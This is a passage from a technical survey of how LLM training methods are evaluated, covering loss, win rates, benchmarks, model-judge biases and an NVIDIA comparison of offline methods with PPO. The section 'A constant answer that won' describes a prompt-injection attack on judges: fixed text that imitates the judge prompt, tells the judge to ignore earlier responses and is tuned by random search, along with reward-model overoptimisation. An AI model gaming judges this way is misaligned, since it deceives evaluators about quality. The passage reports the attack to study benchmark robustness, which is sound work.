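Each offline method has its own loss, so researchers can't rank trained models by comparing losses. They need a measure that applies to every model, but the common measures sometimes rank the same models differently.

### Validation loss and preference accuracy

Validation loss is the loss on examples held out from training. For SFT, it is the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the held-out responses. It helps reveal overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples, but it is a poor guide to quality because giving a held-out response a higher probability lowers the loss whether the response is good or bad. Suppose the validation data in the four-response example contain responses A, B, C and D in equal numbers. The reference model has a loss of 1.39. The RWR policy at $\beta = 1$ has a loss of 1.94, although its expected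 reward is about one point higher. The ideal filtered policy never produces C or D, so its loss is infinite.

Held-out preference accuracy is the share of unseen preference pairs that a model ranks correctly. A DPO policy ranks a pair correctly if the implicit reward $\hat r$ is higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one. The metric tests how well the policy ranks existing responses, which may differ from how well it writes. For example, suppose the reference model gives responses A, B, C and D, ordered from most to least preferred, a probability of 25% each. A policy that gave them 25.3%, 25.1%, 24.9% and 24.7% would rank every pair correctly and still behave almost exactly like the reference model. Noisy labels also limit the accuracy any model can reach.

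### Scores from reward models

The reward model used in training can score a trained policy's responses with little compute, but its scores favour methods that optimise against it, such as PPO. The score can also keep rising after real quality has started to fall, which is called overoptimisation. Lanchantin and colleagues found that responses grew longer during online training on chat prompts because their reward model gave longer responses higher scores. They therefore chose checkpoints by length-normalised reward on about 470 held-out prompts. This corrects for the length bias, but the scores still come from the reward model used in training.

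Using a separate reward model for evaluation reduces how much a language model can raise its score by exploiting mistakes specific to the training reward model. This helps most when the two reward models make different mistakes, which is less likely if both were trained on the same preference comparisons.

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) used an evaluation model in a more controlled way. They trained a "golden" reward model, relabelled a set of preference pairs with it, trained small policies on the new labels, and scored those policies with the same model. The golden model's preferences are correct by definition within the experiment, so the evaluation has no systematic error. The scores measure how well each method recovers those preferences, which may not match people's.

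### Scores, ranks and win rates

A judge can give each response a score from 1 to 10, rank all the models' responses to a prompt, or choose between two responses. Scoring is convenient because a new model needs only one judgement per prompt, but good responses tend to receive similar scores. *SEAL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of eight strong models on tests of coding, mathematics, knowledge and tool use. On three of the four tests, comparing responses in pairs separated the models more widely than scoring them individually. A wider spread doesn't prove that the ranking is more accurate, and none of these tests measured open-ended instruction following.

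Average rank and win rate discard the size of each difference, which can reverse a result. Suppose a judge scores two models on ten prompts:

| | Score on eight prompts | Score on two prompts | Mean score | Average rank | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 1.8 | 20% |
| Model B | 8 | 1 | 6.6 | 1.2 | 80% |

Model B often wins by a small margin and rarely loses, but its losses are large. Someone who uses the model to draft emails might prefer B because they can ask again after a bad response, while a company that sends responses straight to customers might prefer A. The mean is also only as reliable as the judge's scale. If the two scores of 1 were judging errors, they would affect the average rank less than the mean.

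Another weakness of average rank is that it depends on which other models are in the comparison. If we add four models that score 5 on every prompt, Model A still averages 1.8, since it comes second eight times and first twice. Model B now comes sixth on its two bad prompts, so its average worsens to 2.0, behind A, even though neither model's responses have changed.

A model's win rate depends on its opponent. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, DPO's responses beat the SFT model's 78.6% of the time, but beat the dataset's chosen responses only 47.9% of the time. Differences between models' win rates also shrink when the opponent is very strong or very weak. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raising a model's score by one point increases its win rate from 50% to 73% against an equal opponent, but only from 95% to 98% against one that was already three points behind.

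Win rates from different papers may not be comparable, even on the same test set, because the opponent models may differ. For AlpacaEval 2, *InSPO* (2025) names text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, as the opponent, while *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) names a version of GPT-4o from May 2024.

### Quality against KL divergence

If we compare only one checkpoint of each method, the result depends partly on the settings used to train them. In the four-response example, a researcher could make RWR look much worse than filtering, about equal to it, or better, just by changing $\beta$.

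A fairer comparison trains each method at several settings and plots quality against KL divergence from the reference model. If one method's curve is higher throughout, that method gets more quality from the same amount of movement. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how far the developer is willing to let the policy move. For the ideal solutions in the example, the curves pass through these points:

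| KL divergence | Filtering: responses kept | Filtering: expected reward | RWR: expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | A, B and C | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| 0.69 | A and B | 1.50 | 1.70 |
| 1.39 | A only | 2.00 | 2.00 |

RWR is ahead until both methods put all their probability on response A.

These curves are comparable only if all the methods use the same reference model. KL divergence adds up over tokens, so policies that produce longer responses tend to have a higher KL divergence. For reward conditioning, the policy's prompt should include the requested score, while the reference model's prompt should not. The quality measure should not be the training reward model's score, or the curve may keep rising through overoptimisation. A low KL divergence has no value to users in itself, so a method that moves further from the reference model and produces better responses may still be the right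 choice.

Many papers report each method's results at only a single point, rather than across a range of KL divergences. Zhang and colleagues define their goal as reward minus a KL penalty, but the main table for their controlled experiment lists win rates, reward gains and training times, but not KL divergences. DPO gained 1.22 points over the SFT model, and their own offline method, DP3O, gained 1.39. Without the KL divergences, it is hard to tell how much of that difference comes from DP3O moving further from the reference model.

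### The main test sets

| Test set | Prompts | Scoring | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn dialogues in eight categories, from roleplay to coding | Judge's score from 1 to 10 | Longer conversations |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 instructions from five datasets | Win rate against a fixed model | Follow-up requests |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 500 hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts | Weighted win rate against a fixed model | Most everyday requests |
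| WildBench | 1,024 requests from real conversations with chatbots | Judge's scores or comparisons, using a checklist for each request | Objective checks of the answer |
| IFEval | 541 prompts with 25 types of constraint | Share of constraints met, checked by a program | Whether the response is correct or useful |
| IFBench | 300 prompts with 58 other types of constraint | Same as IFEval | Same as IFEval |

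According to the survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), AlpacaEval's judge gives a probability that the tested model's response is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. Version 2 also reports a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for judges' preference for long responses.

Arena-Hard scores partly reflect the size of each win. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, explains that the judge sees each pair of responses twice, with the order reversed, and chooses from five verdicts. A strongly preferred response earns three times as much credit as a slightly preferred one, and a tie earns half as much as a slight preference. Version 2.0 has 253 hard prompts on coding and 247 on mathematics, and the opponent is OpenAI's o3-mini. Version 0.1 used GPT-4 as the opponent, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

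IFEval tests only constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) created the prompts by adding one to three of these constraints to each request. They used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, then checked the prompts by hand.

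The models receive four scores, which combine two ways of counting with two ways of checking. Prompt-level accuracy counts a prompt as a success only if the response meets every constraint, while instruction-level accuracy counts each constraint separately. A response that meets two constraints out of three scores zero on the first measure and two thirds on the second. Strict scoring checks the response as written. Loose scoring also accepts a response if it passes after the checking program removes the first line, the last line or markdown asterisks. This allows an opening such as "Sure, here it is", but it can also pass a response that broke a word limit. In 2023, the same GPT-4 responses scored 76.9% on strict prompt-level accuracy and 85.4% on loose instruction-level accuracy.

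One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and limits the response to fewer than 487 words. A short response with the wrong name would meet that limit. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centric models, handles some of the worst responses by giving zero to any that are incoherent, very repetitive or in the wrong language. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) also uses FollowBench, in which a language model judges constraints that code can't check, such as those on style.

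Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, introduced IFBench to test whether models can follow constraints they haven't practised. They attached new constraints to unreleased user prompts. One constraint asks for two declarative sentences for every question. (*Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) gives the number of prompts as 294, so papers may be using slightly different versions.)

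### Which test sets still separate models?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) calls a test saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest level observed, and stagnated if the scores are indistinguishable but further improvement looks possible. Its saturation index is $\exp(-R^2)$, where $R$ is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by its standard error. Of 60 tests, 29 had an index of at least 0.7. Older tests and those with fewer prompts tended to be more saturated, and open-ended tests were no less saturated than closed-ended ones.

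A test that is saturated in this sense no longer distinguishes between the leading models. It may still distinguish between the much smaller models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, that are often used to compare training methods.

IFEval scores have little room left to rise. Pyatkin and colleagues described the benchmark as saturated in 2025, when models with as few as 2 billion parameters were scoring above 80%. At the time, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Current leading models are much stronger, so those IFBench scores are out of date, but *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* still used IFBench as the harder test in August 2026.

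The choice between IFEval and IFBench can change how large the difference between methods appears. Pyatkin and colleagues trained the same model on the same prompts using either DPO or the online method GRPO. GRPO scored 10 points higher on IFEval, whose constraint types were in the training data, but only 1.3 points higher on IFBench.

Arena-Hard v2.0 has limited room to measure improvement in strong models. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, already scored 86.8 on the hard prompts and 92.4 on creative writing. Weak models cluster near zero. *RSI Arena* (2026) tested ten models that AI agents had produced, and nine of them scored between 1.9 and 5.9. Three tied at 4.9, but the same three scored −13.4, −16.3 and −17.5 on WildBench, whose scale extends well below zero. In the middle of the range,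 Arena-Hard can't reliably rank models of similar quality. When Yorke ran the same judge three times on the same responses, GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 models.

MT-Bench separates training methods poorly. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with DPO and with IPO, another offline method that uses preference pairs, and both models scored 6.5. On AlpacaEval 2, their length-controlled win rates differed, at 18.2% for DPO and 14.4% for IPO. MT-Bench scores seem to have stalled for these models well below the maximum of 10.

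AlpacaEval 2 still separates such models, but high scores have become harder to interpret. Lanchantin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics and then on chat prompts, and its length-controlled win rate reached 78.8%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model, without this extra training, had a win rate of 43.5%. However, the smaller model solved only 33.3% of the mathematics problems in MATH500, while the larger one solved 67.2%. The AlpacaEval result reflects a real change in how judges rated the responses, but it is not a general ranking of the two models.

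### Do gains in helpfulness carry over to precise instructions?

AlpacaEval mainly measures whether a judge likes a response, while IFEval and IFBench measure whether it meets exact constraints. The two goals can conflict. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a user asking for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word more than once. A model can write a good recipe that repeats words, or avoid repetition and write a worse recipe.

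Their results for versions of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, show how training affects both abilities:

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO with constraint rewards | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO with constraint and preference rewards | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

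DPO improved all three scores, which suggests that some of the gain from preference training carries over to following constraints. The evidence is weak, though, because Tülu 3's preference data also included prompts with constraints. Further training on constraints alone raised IFEval and IFBench but erased more than half of DPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2. When GPT-4.1 judged responses to the prompts with the constraints removed, it also preferred the responses from before the constraint training.

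In an extreme case, a model answered a question about a flower shop's profits by repeating the keywords it had been told to include. Another model, given constraint training directly after pretraining, scored 87.8 on IFEval but 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2.

To reduce this problem, Pyatkin and colleagues added a preference reward model. Responses that earned a positive constraint reward received an extra point if the reward model scored them above 7, roughly its average score, and had half a point deducted otherwise. This recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval 2 but lost most of the gain on IFBench.

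Lanchantin and colleagues found a similar conflict between chat and mathematics, another task with checkable answers. Online DPO on chat prompts alone raised AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate from 32.0% to 62.8% but lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on mathematics alone raised MATH500 accuracy to 58.7% but the AlpacaEval win rate only to 36.2%. A model trained on both kinds of prompt reached 57.3% on MATH500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval.

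## How reliable are the human and model judges?

MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and WildBench all use a language model to judge responses. Model judges are fast and cheap, and researchers usually justify using one by showing that it agrees with people. How well this agreement justifies using the judge depends on how often people agree with one another, and on whether the judge's errors favour one training method over another.

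### How researchers prompt a model judge

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) described three kinds of prompt for a model judge in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. In reference-guided grading, the prompt also includes a solution to compare against.

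AlpacaEval 2's prompt labels the two responses "m" and "M" and has the judge give only the label of the better one. Arena-Hard's prompt, as *JudgeBench* (2024) describes it, has the judge write its own answer before analysing the two responses and giving a verdict.

A model judge is less likely to accept a mistake in the responses if it writes its own answer first. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. It accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt, in 6 when it had to solve the problem first, and in 3 when the prompt included a solution it had written separately.

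### What agreement with people means

For MT-Bench, 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on answers from six models. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the rates were 66% and 63%.

A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose 75% of people prefer response A to response B on every prompt. Two people chosen at random then agree 62.5% of the time ($0.75^2 + 0.25^2$), while a judge that always picks A agrees with a random person 75% of the time. A similar pattern appears in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), where GPT-4.1 gave the same rating as one person on 80% of responses and as another on 62%, although the two people matched on only 56%.

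A fairer test compares both the model and a held-out person with the combined ratings of a group. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* for code summaries, commit messages (notes describing a code change) and code readability. The best model judges from earlier studies all fell below the human baseline overall. Some seemed to beat people on the items people disagreed about most, but selecting items for that disagreement lowers the measured agreement of those same people. A person left out of the selection can gain the same apparent advantage. Three newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did not consistently do better. These were software tasks, but the statistical problem also applies to chat.

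The MT-Bench figures have barely moved since 2023. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found 79% to 85% agreement with people when they left out ties. They also reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

with $p_o$ for the share of items on which the two raters agree and $p_e$ for the share on which they would agree by luck alone. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The judges scored between 0.38 and 0.51.

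Much of the gap between the percentages and the kappas seems to come from cases where the judge and the person disagree about whether either response is better. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it. With two options and 50% chance agreement, 85% agreement still gives a kappa of 0.70. The percentages leave out ties, while the kappas appear to include them. The 66% agreement from 2023, which included ties, gives a kappa of 0.49 if chance agreement is one third.

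Newer models have improved much more at judging correctness than at matching human judgments. On JudgeBench, whose labels reflect objective correctness, kappa rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.61 for GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.88. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o scored 0.451 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.457. Disagreement between people may limit how high a judge can score on MT-Bench. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) calls a rating task "indeterminate" when more than one rating can be correct.

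Agreement also depends on how definite the question is. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with people 90% to 93% of the time about whether responses had recalled certain facts. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) found 86.7% agreement between judge and person, and 88.9% between people, on whether a chatbot's response broke a specific rule. For choices between research ideas, *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) reports 64% to 65% agreement between judge and person, 44% between people, and 82% between two model judges. Most disagreements there involved ties, and models and people picked opposite winners in at most 10% of comparisons. The two models' agreement doesn't show that they are right, because they may share biases.

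### Answer order

Some judges change their verdict when the two responses swap places. One suspected cause is that language models process text from left to right and may give more weight to what comes earlier, but this can't explain judges that favour the second response.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced pairs of similar quality, and had model judges compare each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of pairs and favoured whichever response came first in 30%. Claude v1 gave the same verdict for only 24% and favoured whichever came first in 75%.

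Many newer judges are less affected by response order. Norman and colleagues showed judges every pair in both orders and measured how far the first response's share of wins was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen also had the highest test-retest reliability, 0.992, so a judge can be highly repeatable and still biased. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) found that swapping the order hardly affected five judges from 2026.

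Order still matters in harder comparisons. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), judges had to choose between two summaries, and swapping them reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 4 percentage points on MT-Bench, but in *BayesJudge* (2026) it chose whichever summary came second in 794 of the 908 pairs where its verdict depended on the order. A judge that passes an order test on one task may therefore fail on another.

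If the order of the responses is random, position bias doesn't favour either method, but it makes differences look smaller. For example, if a model truly wins 80% of comparisons but the judge decides 30% of them by position alone, the measured win rate would be 71%.

### Length

Longer answers often contain more useful detail, so a judge trained on human preferences can learn to treat length itself as a sign of quality. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, cite AlpacaEval data in which people preferred the longer response 64% of the time and GPT-4 68% of the time.

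To separate the effect of length from that of content, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues added a reworded copy of the numbered list, with no new information, to each of 23 answers. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the longer version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in 2.

As a judge, GPT-4 was still sensitive to length when the extra text could contain new detail. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) compared a version of GPT-4 with its own standard answers. The model won 22.9% of the time when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

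Current judges seem less biased toward longer responses. Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 between length difference and verdict for all 21 judges, though they used only one prompt and one measure of length. A correlation near zero doesn't rule out bias, because the longer responses might have been worse in other ways. Padding can also hurt an answer by making it look long-winded instead of thorough, so Lukassen and colleagues tested padding on both the better and the worse answer.

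### Length-controlled win rates

Dubois and colleagues' length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if its responses were the same length as its opponent's. It uses a regression that predicts the judge's verdict on prompt $x$:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + \psi\gamma_x\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model, $\theta$ is the model's overall strength relative to the opponent, $\Delta$ is the difference in length and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in length has less effect. The last term allows for prompts that are unusually easy or hard for the opponent.

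The calculation has four steps:

1. The judge compares the model's responses with the opponent's on all 805 prompts.
2. A regression across all the models on the leaderboard estimates the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of each prompt.
3. A separate regression for the tested model estimates $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$.
4. The software sets the length term to zero, predicts the chance of winning on each prompt, and averages the results.

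For example, suppose a model has $\theta = -0.4$ and $\phi = 1$, the prompt term is zero, and its response is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's. The length term is then 0.76, and the predicted chance of winning is 59%. Setting the length term to zero reduces that chance to 40%.

With this correction, GPT-4's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% between the concise and detailed prompts. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction can also reverse a ranking. One Mistral model trained with DPO wrote responses more than twice as long as those of a June 2023 version of GPT-4. Its raw win rate was 34.9%, against 15.8% for GPT-4, but after the correction it scored 30.0% and GPT-4 scored 30.2%.

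The main objection is that longer answers are sometimes better. If a model's longer answers win because they include a step that the opponent left out, the regression may attribute those wins to length and remove credit the model deserves. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the user wants to compare answers of equal length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that many requests have no well-defined correct length. It also finds that one model's length-controlled win rate still varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length the model was told to aim for. Either the correction left some length bias in place, or the answers differed in quality at different lengths.

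The correction also creates a new way to cheat. A developer could cut a model's bad responses to a few characters, so that the regression attributes their losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues did this with GPT-4's responses, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. They added a penalty on large values of $\phi$, which reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

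### Tone and confidence

The way a response presents a claim may influence a judge that can't check it. Lukassen and colleagues rewrote answers in cheerful, sad, angry and fearful tones. The effect was strongest on typed decision models, which give a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. When the better answer had an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The 2026 language-model judges were less biased overall.

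Confident self-praise alone did little to sway GPT-4 as a judge. Zheng, Pang and colleagues submitted fixed texts that claimed to be accurate, complete and well organised but did not answer the question, and GPT-4 gave each a win rate below 1%. GPT-4's failures on the mathematics questions suggest that a plausible answer with a hidden error is a greater risk.

### Preference for related models

A model judge may favour its own responses because they match its style and its standards for a good answer. This is hard to measure because a strong model's responses may be better. In 2023, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than human judges gave it, and Claude v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. They had too little data to establish a bias.

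Later studies of self-preference adjusted for answer quality. *Play Favorites* (2025) found self-preference in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in older Claude models, and a bias against its own answers in Llama 3 8B. The GPT and Claude judges also tended to favour other models from their own families. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers more favourably than other judges did.

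The direction of the bias can depend on the task. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found that judges were slightly more lenient towards models from their own family. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), which measured how easily models give in to pressure from users, two judges disagreed about 30 sampled responses from models that shared a developer with one of the judges. That judge was stricter in 24 of them.

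A model judge can also favour a model trained on a related model's answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this bias preference leakage in *Preference Leakage*. They gave 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3, and trained a separate copy of a small model on each one's answers. They then compared these student models in pairs, with the original models as judges. The leakage score is the percentage by which a related judge's win rate for its student exceeds the average of both judges' win rates for that student. If the related judge gives a student 60% and the other judge gives it 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%.

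The average score was 23.6% for Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, and about zero for students of GPT-4o and Llama. The GPT-Gemini score fell to 8.9% when the judges were different models from the same series as the teachers, and to 2.8% when they were from older series in the same families.

The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' responses, but a small classifier was 82.4% accurate at identifying which student wrote a response. Formatting seems to be one of the clues. Li and colleagues tested this by having another model rewrite the responses without changing their meaning. For the GPT and Gemini pair, removing distinctive formatting lowered the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.8%, and removing distinctive style lowered it to 9.0%.

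### A constant answer that won

Zheng, Pang and colleagues showed that a program that returns the same text for every prompt can score well. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

The text worked by imitating the judge's prompt. It appeared to end the response early, then included an order to ignore the responses above and a fake instruction, "Output nothing", with two empty responses. The judge compared these equally good responses and tended to pick the first, which carried the cheating program's label. The text's layout also allowed for the other order, so swapping the responses did not prevent the attack.

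This handwritten version had a raw win rate of 59.5%, which length control raised to 76.8% because the text was short. Zheng, Pang and colleagues then added a string of characters before the text and changed the string at random, keeping changes that raised the judge's preference on a separate set of public prompts. This raised the length-controlled win rate to 86.5%.

Neither of the two defences tested was enough to stop the attack. Keeping the exact judging prompt secret and publishing only reworded versions did not prevent a win rate of 92.1% with a Llama 3 judge. A filter for improbable text did not catch the attack consistently, because the handwritten version was no more improbable than some ordinary responses. The paper calls for benchmark developers to add specialised detectors.

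An ordinary training run is unlikely to produce such an elaborate trick. But the random search kept whatever raised the judge's score, and training a model against a judge similarly favors outputs that score well.

### Why bias matters more when comparing training methods

Differences between models are often large enough to show up even when the judge is biased. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each judge the same five models. The win rates differed between judges, but the ranking was the same. With GPT-4 as the judge, win rates ranged from 19.3% to 50.0%.

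Judges are less reliable when the models they compare are close in quality. In 2023, agreement between GPT-4 and people was about 70% for the most evenly matched models and nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. Studies of training methods usually start from the same model and similar data, so the differences between the resulting models are smaller than those between unrelated models.

A judge's random errors average out over many prompts, but a consistent bias does not. Suppose two methods produce equally good responses, but one method's are a standard deviation longer. If the length coefficient $\phi$ is 1, the method with longer responses wins 68% of the time instead of 50%. With 805 prompts, the standard error is less than 2 percentage points, so the result looks conclusive. If several such methods differ in response length, the judge ranks them by length.

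Training methods affect length differently. Filtering and RWR imitate responses from a dataset, so their outputs stay close in length to the selected or weighted responses. Methods that optimise a reward can move further from those lengths, and in Lanchantin and colleagues' online training, responses kept growing. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes excessive length as a problem for both RLHF and DPO. Its version of DPO adds $\omega(|y_c| - |y_r|)$ inside the sigmoid of the loss, where $|y_c|$ and $|y_r|$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses in tokens. If the chosen response is 200 tokens longer and $\omega = 0.005$, this term adds 1 to the chosen response's lead, so the policy learns less from that pair.

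Using the same judge to label the training data and to score the results adds another distortion. If the judge gives higher ratings to answers with bullet points, training on its labels teaches the policy to use them, which then raises the policy's test score. The method that fits the judge's preferences most closely may score highest even if people see no improvement.

Li and colleagues' experiment suggests that the size of this effect varies with the training set-up. The leakage score was 23.6% for SFT on answers the judges had written, but 5.2% for DPO on pairs the judges had labelled. This doesn't prove that DPO is less vulnerable, because the judges' role in creating the data also differed. Still, a study comparing these two set-ups could give SFT more undeserved credit than DPO.

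### Which remedies work?

Swapping the order is the best-supported remedy for order bias. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues counted a win only if the judge chose the same response in both orders, and otherwise recorded a tie. With graded verdicts, *The Format is the Filter* (2026) separates the judge's preference from its order bias. Let $v_1$ be the verdict in favour of the first response, from −2 to 2, and $v_2$ the verdict in favour of whichever response comes first after the swap. Then

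$$\text{preference} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{2}, \qquad \text{order bias} = \frac{v_1 + v_2}{2}.$$

If the judge strongly prefers the first response ($v_1 = 2$) but declares a tie after the swap ($v_2 = 0$), its preference and its order bias both equal 1. The method doubles the number of judgements and does not correct for length bias or self-preference.

Hiding the models' names has little effect on self-preference, since the text still carries each model's style. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, revealing the names reduced the bias by about 8%.

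Using several judges can reduce the effect of a preference that only one of them has. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed panels of different models for this reason. A panel can't remove a bias that all its members share, such as a preference for long answers. *CAREBench* instead used a regression to adjust for each judge's strictness and its leniency towards models from its own family.

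Rubrics, which list the criteria for a good response, make the question more definite but may not make the judge impartial. Removing the rubric did not weaken self-preference in the medical study. Li and colleagues measured how much more often a judge's errors favoured responses from related models than responses from others. The difference was 17.8 points at the start, 18.3 with a changed prompt and 15.6 when the judge reasoned step by step. Statistical calibration, which adjusted the scores using a held-out set of examples, reduced it to 7.3.

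Human spot checks can find errors that model judges share, especially if they include difficult cases. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, three people labelled 200 samples, including 60 where the two model judges disagreed. On those 60, the human majority agreed with Claude Opus 5 in 29 cases and with GPT-5.6 Sol in 27, and agreement among the three people (kappa) fell from 0.79 to 0.46.

When the aim is to compare training methods, the spot check should report the judge's errors separately for each method. Suppose people prefer each of two methods on half the prompts, and the judge agrees with them 85% of the time. The result is still 50–50 if the judge's errors are evenly split, but if they all favour the same method, that method appears to win 65% to 35%.

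## What did NVIDIA's comparison of offline methods with PPO find?

In 2023, Hu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained one language model separately with filtering, RWR, reward conditioning and PPO, then compared the four resulting models with each other and with the SFT model. Conditioning and PPO performed much better than the other methods, and conditioning needed far less compute than PPO. But the experiment was small, and its judging had several weaknesses that later research on model judges documented, so some of the gaps are much more reliable than others.

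### The experiment and its scores

The policy had 8 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues trained a reward model on human preference data and used it to score a fixed set of about 100,000 responses for the offline methods. PPO used the same number of samples, but the policy being trained generated all of them, in batches of 1,024. PPO had a KL coefficient of 0.01 and a tenth of the offline methods' learning rate. The paper reports one configuration per method, and Hu and colleagues say they obtained their results without careful tuning.

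For the test, each model answered 160 prompts. Half came from MT-Bench and half from the Vicuna benchmark, an older set of 80 questions from the same research group. The models used greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most probable next token, so each gave one fixed answer per prompt. GPT-4 then scored the answers from 1 to 10:

| Method | Vicuna benchmark | MT-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
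| SFT | 6.62 | 6.29 | 6.45 |
| Filtering | 6.33 | 5.78 | 6.05 |
| RWR | 5.93 | 5.31 | 5.62 |
| Conditioning | 7.65 | 6.47 | 7.06 |
| PPO | 7.42 | 6.62 | 7.02 |

Conditioning scored highest on the Vicuna questions, and PPO scored highest on MT-Bench. Filtering and RWR both scored below the SFT model, even though they used reward scores and SFT did not. Hu and colleagues had expected these two methods to beat SFT and suggested that they might need more tuning.

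People also ranked the five models' answers to each prompt, and each answer earned from 5 points for the best to 1 for the worst. Conditioning scored highest, followed by PPO, filtering, SFT and RWR. Hu and colleagues converted GPT-4's scores to ranks in the same way and found that the results correlated very highly with the human rankings.

SFT's average GPT-4 score is 0.40 points higher than filtering's, but filtering has the better average rank. Ranks don't reflect the size of each lead, so filtering must have scored higher than SFT by small margins on many prompts and lower by larger margins on others. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether filtering helped or hurt.

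### Two versions of the paper

Hu and colleagues published two versions of this paper with different accounts of the experiment. The first has "Offline Reinforcement Learning" in its title, and the second has "Offline Learning".

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Name for conditioning | Decision Transformer | Conditional alignment |
| Conditioning against PPO | Slightly better | Comparable |
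| Training data | Includes 33,300 responses that a model generated | A different description |
| Prompts in the human ranking | 100, without code or mathematics | 160 |
| A100 GPU hours for conditioning | 90 | 65 |
| A100 GPU hours for PPO | 730 | 730 |
| GPT-4 scores | As in the table above | Identical |

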